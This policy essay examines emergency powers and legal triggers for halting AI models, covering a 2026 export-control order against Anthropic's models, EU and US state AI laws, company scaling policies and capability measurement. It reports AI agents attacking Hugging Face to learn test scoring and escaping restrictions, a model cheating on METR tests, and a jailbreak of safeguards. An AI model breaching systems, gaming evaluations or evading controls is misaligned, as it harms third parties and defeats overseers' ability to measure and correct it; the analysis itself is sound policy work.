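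One objection is that the rising vote thresholds might end emergency powers while the country still needed them. The Covid-19 emergency declared in March 2020 would have needed 80 percent support in both houses to continue by late September, before the deadliest winter of the pandemic. In March 2022 the Senate voted 48–47 to end the emergency, so by then it might have failed even the lowest threshold in the table.

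Supporters of the scheme can reply that six months is long enough to pass an ordinary law, which needs only simple majorities and the President's signature. But Congress often misses such deadlines, as it did with the Defense Production Act. If Ackerman's rule applied to 50 emergencies, each house would also have to hold about 300 votes a year, many of them on sanctions that hardly anyone opposes.

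The scheme therefore makes most sense for powers that severely restrict people's freedom, such as the detentions Ackerman had in mind. For milder powers, a single vote might be enough. Senator Mike Lee's 2019 bill would have ended most new emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them.

South Africa's 1996 constitution has a milder form of escalating majorities. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and extensions after the first need the support of 60 percent of its members. During the pandemic, however, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister renew it month by month, and it lasted about two years. The government may have had other reasons for choosing that law, but strict rules for extending one emergency power do little if officials can use another with looser rules.

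### Tariffs under an emergency law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) sets a stricter condition than the National Emergencies Act by also requiring the President to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the United States. He may then block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents used this power mainly for sanctions until President Trump imposed tariffs with it in 2025.

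On 2 April he announced rates of 34 percent for China, 20 percent for the European Union and 46 percent for Vietnam, as The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) recounts. Within about a week he raised the Chinese rate to 84 percent and, a day later, to 125 percent. With his earlier tariff over drug trafficking, the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

It looked doubtful that the trade deficits met the condition of being an unusual threat, because they had lasted for decades and the President's own order called them "large and persistent". But when the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it decided only what the statute allows a President to do, and left open whether the deficits counted as an emergency.

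The government argued that IEEPA authorized the tariffs because it lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the statute lists many specific actions but never mentions tariffs or duties, and that when Congress lets a President impose tariffs, it does so clearly and with limits. No President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost 50 years.

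Roberts and two other justices went further, writing that Congress must clearly authorise a power of such economic importance, and that emergency laws are no exception. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough, so this stricter rule for emergency laws did not have majority support.

The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* argues that a ruling for the government would have let a later President use the same law to restrict trade over climate change. Presidents of either party can be tempted to stretch emergency powers. Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* also criticises President Biden for using them to try to cancel hundreds of billions of dollars in student debt.

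Enforcing the limit on the power took a year. By then the government had collected more than $130 billion in tariffs, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps such tariffs at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

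### The order to Anthropic, June 2026

In June 2026 the American government used export-control law to take two AI models off the market. No statute gave it a dedicated power to stop a dangerous model.

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both were versions of the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Dawn published the Reuters report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

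Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. With their prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of this, senior officials held a series of tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

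Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Lutnick did not explain what evidence supported this. The requirement applied "until further notice" and carried criminal and civil penalties, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard.

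### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow because it did not unlock Fable 5's more dangerous abilities and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company acknowledged that perfect resistance to such techniques is probably impossible. It wrote that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

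Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts also doubted the danger. About 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that several other models were already used daily to find flaws, and that the order deprived defenders of the best tools.

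If they were right, this was a damaging false trigger. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals piloting it. The government never published the evidence that would show whether the trigger was false.

Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

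### Stretching export controls

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order stated explicitly that it created no licensing requirement. Lutnick therefore relied on older powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines.

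One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence because its product might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Officials give this notice in an unpublished "is-informed" letter. They had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security.

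The letter to Anthropic differed in several ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. It also had to count using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally is not one. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. Finally, the letter turned a rule about spies in particular countries into a restriction on every foreigner, even those living in the United States.

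The order's legal weakness resembles that of the emergency tariffs, because in both cases the government read a broad new power into a law written for something narrower. This does not prove that the order was unlawful, though an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

### The argument for speed

The administration's defenders argued that officials had to act immediately. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, supported the order and expected that Anthropic could easily resolve the problem.

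There is a good case for this. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and a technique for bypassing its safeguards could spread online in hours, while a new regulation takes months. An ordinary export licence involves the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. If the bypass had exposed the model's full hacking ability, waiting for certainty could have been a serious mistake.

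But urgency justifies only the first few days of the suspension. Officials could have suspended access that evening and still set a date by which they had to publish their reasons or lift the order. They could also have asked for a second opinion once the models were offline. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but that another part of the department was responsible for such evaluations.

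### How access returned

Lutnick first relaxed the restrictions on 26 June, exempting a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on future releases. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

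Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. It also promised officials early access to its most advanced models and computing power for their research. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, as it had been at release.

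The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. By contrast, the owner of a nuclear plant in Column 4 has a letter listing what it must do to leave the column.

The order also affected companies it was not addressed to. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to approved customers at the government's request. Kessler later told Congress that developers now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

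Few existing AI rules would have handled the return better. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specified when it could start again. Representative Ted Lieu cited the June restrictions in support of a bill that would create a dedicated shutdown power (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

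In September, a reporter asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. He replied, "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

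## Triggers already in AI laws and company policies

Lutnick had to adapt an export rule because Congress had never created a power to stop a dangerous AI model. The AI laws that do contain triggers mostly require developers to publish documents, run tests and report incidents once the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold. Of the laws in the European Union, California and New York, only the EU's also lets officials take a general-purpose model off the market. Triggers based on what a model can do appear mainly in companies' own policies.

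### The EU AI Act

The AI Act uses computing power as a proxy for capability because a developer can count operations before it knows what a model can do. *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and classifies it as a systemic risk. A computing cluster just large enough to need reporting under President Biden's 2023 order would pass this threshold in about three days at 40 percent of full speed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

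*Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a large training run may therefore have to give notice before the run starts. The company can argue that its model is an exception, but the classification stands unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider such a decision after six months if new reasons have arisen.

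Classification obliges the developer to test the model, reduce the risks it poses across the EU and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for advanced models (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to do this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with American and Chinese rules. Signatories define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one that no current model has reached. They report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

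Unlike the measures above, the Commission's enforcement powers can stop a model. They have applied since 2 August 2026 and are used in sequence. The AI Office first asks for documents. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

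The condition for a recall, the most severe measure, is the vaguest. The Commission can request steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a recall request need only be "necessary and appropriate". That standard is close to the finding required for a priority order under the Defense Production Act. A developer could still argue in court that a recall was disproportionate. The article also sets no conditions for putting a recalled model back on sale, although the Commission can close a case by making a developer's promises legally binding.

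The European Commission calls informal dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and intends to use its formal powers when dialogue falls short. Limited staff may be part of the reason. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit for the riskiest models as small, and outside experts able to evaluate those models as even scarcer. It cites a recommendation to expand the unit to at least 160 people by 2030.

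### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. Every developer of a covered model must publish basic information with each new model and report critical safety incidents.

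Heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they define and test dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they apply. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

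SB 53 makes a company's own capability thresholds enforceable but does not set any itself. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the largest companies. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

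Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have already happened, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger, which gives the state a source of information the company does not control.

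A threshold set at a fixed number of operations may become outdated, as the Dow thresholds did when stock prices rose. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The version legislators passed in June 2025 included a stop rule that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the developer would have made the first judgement of that risk. The rule was removed in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, who objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The technology industry had also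 pressed for changes, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

The final text of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, including its definition of a covered model. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill had also required that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train. New York gives developers less time to report an incident than California does and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

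| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Time to report an incident | Two or five days for some serious incidents, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
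| Power to stop a model | Yes, since August 2026 | No | No |

### How companies test a threshold

Company policies use AI capability itself as the trigger, in the if-then form that Karnofsky described. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, counted up to 20 companies that had promised to publish such a policy, under commitments made at a summit in Seoul. He is policy director at METR, a Californian nonprofit that develops tests for dangerous AI capabilities and helped to devise these policies.

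Testing usually starts with written questions and automated tasks, which are easy to repeat. If a model does well, the company may run a trial with people. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average. Those who also had the model, without its usual safeguards, scored 63 percent, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic had calculated beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of five or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but too close to it for the company to be confident that the risk was acceptable.

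Company executives make the final decision. At Anthropic, under the policy then in force, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the decision after reading a report on the tests. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation to the leadership, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The same company writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and bears any losses from acting on it. Painter wanted more outside review because a company can publish many test results without showing that they establish an upper limit on what its model can do.

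### Four activations

Anthropic and OpenAI have announced four major activations since May 2025.

| Date | Model | Level reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | AI Safety Level 3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Anthropic could not rule it out |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High, for biology and chemistry | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
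| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High, for cybersecurity | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical, for cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule it out in August, then confirmed it |

In the first three cases, the company acted because it could not show that the model was below the threshold, and the fourth began the same way. Unlike the NRC at Davis-Besse, the companies did not wait for proof of danger. Karnofsky had recommended this approach in 2024.

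The triggers led to new safeguards, but all three models still went on sale. Anthropic added classifiers that block dangerous conversations about weapons, and limited how fast data could leave its systems to slow down anyone trying to steal the model's weights. OpenAI added monitoring for biological misuse to ChatGPT agent. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it began verifying users who wanted the model for advanced security work and redirected some suspicious requests to a weaker model.

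OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. It confirmed the designation on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. Only a small group of testers received the full hacking abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's models had gone from triggering the High level for cyber to triggering the Critical level in about seven months.

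One activation also raised a question about compliance with California's new law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against model misbehavior that its own framework required at the High level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has reason to write clearer thresholds, but also to promise less.

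### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained the best-known if-then commitment. The company pledged that if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

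In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

Anthropic explained that its tests often left it unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger had arrived. It said governments had also not adopted the rules it hoped its example would encourage. Some of the higher safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states, were more than one company could achieve without help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued.

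Critics replied that Anthropic had weakened the rule just as it was close to constraining the company, and the timing supports them. In May 2025, about a week before Claude Opus 4 triggered its security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In early February 2026, the company acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the next threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. Painter told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

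Karnofsky defended the new policy. He is not a neutral judge, since he joined Anthropic in 2025, worked on the revision and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, but he had also done much to promote the original idea. He conceded that some of the hopes behind that idea now looked untenable, because political support for slowing AI down had fallen well short of what he and others wanted. But he thought the habit of testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behave and had shaped SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

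Some critics concluded that safety advocates should have pressed for direct regulation, such as licences or liability for harm, instead of conditional promises. Karnofsky answered that attempts to slow AI directly had made even less progress.

He explains why Anthropic changed the rule, but he does not answer the critics' charge. The pledge was most credible while it required little sacrifice, and the company withdrew it when the sacrifice became substantial. A reasonable argument for the withdrawal is that a company facing a requirement it cannot meet has a reason to interpret its own tests leniently. But the same argument would apply to any voluntary pledge to stop while rivals continue. The early design that Painter described had an escape clause for this situation, but a developer that used it had to tell the authorities that the risk was already intolerable and call for state intervention.

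### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses of 2026

A capability threshold also depends on the developer knowing what its models are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

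| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |
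| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent gets around internet restrictions during training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
| 28 September | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

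OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after it began and four days after the victim made it public. Anthropic was no better at detecting breaches by its own models. On 30 July it disclosed that they had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April.

The reporting deadlines in California and New York run from discovery, like the repair deadlines in a nuclear plant's licence, so they do not shorten a delay in discovering an incident. If the attack counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it. It may not have counted, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. Without that level of harm, the attack would count only if the state could show that the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

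The pauses were substantial, but they came mostly from incidents and OpenAI's doubts about its own controls. No regulator ordered them. The companies chose what to stop and when to restart, and OpenAI would resume the training it halted in September once it was confident in additional safeguards. Accounts differ on what prompted that pause. OpenAI's report linked it to the agent of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

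The EU's law was the most useful to a public authority trying to follow these events. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, Punto Informatico reported in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The article on systemic risks supports the Commission's position, because it mentions risks from a model's development as well as its sale. On the official's reading, however, the law would apply only after the tests had gone wrong.

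The AI Office first asked the largest developers about outside testing and monitoring, then on 6 November sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirming that the companies had been reporting incidents. The Commission still did not know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe, and had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

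## Measuring AI capability well enough to trigger a legal duty

A law that imposes duties once AI reaches a given capability needs a signal that officials can obtain in time and defend in court. Five candidates are in use or under discussion: training compute, scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), the length of task a model can complete, expert-run tests for dangerous abilities, and incident reports. None is as quick or as public as the S&P 500. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom, describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what anyone can measure.

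| Signal | Timing | Accuracy | Who holds the data | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Rough, and declining | Developers and data centres | Large runs are hard to hide, but developers can reach similar ability with less |
| Benchmark scores | Once a model exists | Good until models approach the top score | Anyone with access to the model | Easy, by training for the test |
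| Task length | Weeks or months after a model exists | Very uncertain for the best models | Testers and developers | Fairly easy, because there are few long tasks |
| Expert-run tests | Before release, if the developer cooperates | Closest to the danger, but without agreed methods | Mostly developers | Fairly easy, by testing half-heartedly |
| Reported incidents | After something goes wrong | Real events, but an incomplete count | Developers and victims | Easy, by not looking |

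### Training compute

Compute is the earliest signal of capability, which is why the EU relies on it. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as a first filter. Companies can usually tell whether a compute threshold covers them because training runs differ so much in size. Models trained with more compute also still tend to be more capable.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, barely above the EU's threshold and far below California's. At the fastest rate, the amount would fall below both thresholds within a year.

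Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging one they already have. They can also give a finished model more computing time for each answer, known as inference compute, which *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing thresholds counts. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the large gains of 2025 on mathematics and science tests came mostly without bigger training runs.

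Compute therefore suits a duty to register or test a model, where a mistake does little harm, but is a weak basis for stopping a model. A visible threshold could also prompt developers to rush out a model before the duty applies, much as traders sell early when they expect a trading halt (the magnet effect).

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

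Epoch AI corrected errors in the benchmark and cut the tier to 43 problems between the two tests, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Faulty problems may have lowered the early score, but they cannot explain most of the rise. If a 2025 law had set its threshold at half the problems on this test, its drafters would already need a new test to tell the strongest models apart.

Scores may also be a poor guide to capability in kinds of work the tests don't cover. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models directly on such problems, so progress may have been slower elsewhere.

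### Task length

METR's measure expresses difficulty as human working time. The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, has three main steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

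For GPT-5 the result was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The measure becomes unreliable when models can do nearly everything in the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the version METR introduced in January 2026 were 16 hours or longer. METR therefore called results above 16 hours unreliable. Even below that level, the uncertainty was large. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

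When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods. This made the measurement of its capability much more uncertain, because the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
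| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Under a law with a 40-hour threshold, whether the model was covered would have depended on the scoring rule. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

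Results from real work are also much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The task length at which agents succeed half the time was therefore a few hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with about a week on METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such figures that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do on real projects. Both measures may be correct because they use different tasks, but a law would have to specify which tasks count.

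The measure has practical problems too. A test run takes at least one or two weeks, publishing the results can take much longer, and METR skips some models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's 2025 data included only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, all on publicly known topics. A developer could raise its model's score by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

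### Expert-run tests and access to evidence

Tests of a specific dangerous ability, such as Anthropic's trial of weapons planning, come closest to measuring what a law is meant to prevent. But there is no agreed way to measure some of the most serious dangers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed an OpenAI proposal for federal regulation and found none for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. In her view, a duty to monitor recursive self-improvement cannot bind anyone until there is a way to measure it.

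Companies have written thresholds for AI research anyway. Google DeepMind's refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while Anthropic's refers to doubling the rate of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) illustrates Anthropic's threshold with an example. If compute and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so a developer that achieved this in one year would meet the threshold.

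In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

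The interval includes 2, so this measurement could not establish whether progress had doubled, even though METR had far more access than outsiders usually get. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. If a company recalculates its normal rate every year, faster progress raises the baseline and therefore the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that an industry-wide baseline is possible, which would give each company less control over the result.

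Outsiders cannot easily check such a finding. Part of the evidence came from unreleased models, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up too, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

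That is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a regulator. A legal trigger based on this kind of evidence would need an official with the right to see all of it. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar limitation because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR warned the public not to treat the test as formal oversight.

### Reported incidents

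Incidents show what models do outside a test, but they are a lagging signal, like a bank's capital ratio. They are also hard to define. Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later it was still not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

The number of reports also depends on how hard a developer looks for incidents. METR was partly reassured by the misbehaviour OpenAI had found in GPT-5.6 Sol, because finding it suggested that the company's monitoring worked. It would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. Serious incidents are a good reason to start an investigation, but a lack of reported incidents is poor evidence of safety, because weaker monitoring or better concealment could also reduce reports.

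### Illustration: the cost of delay

If a signal doubles every four months and the government issues an order *L* months after the signal crosses the threshold, the signal will by then be 2^(*L*/4) times the threshold.

| Lag | Level when the order arrives | If the threshold was a 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 2.8 times the threshold | About 28 hours |
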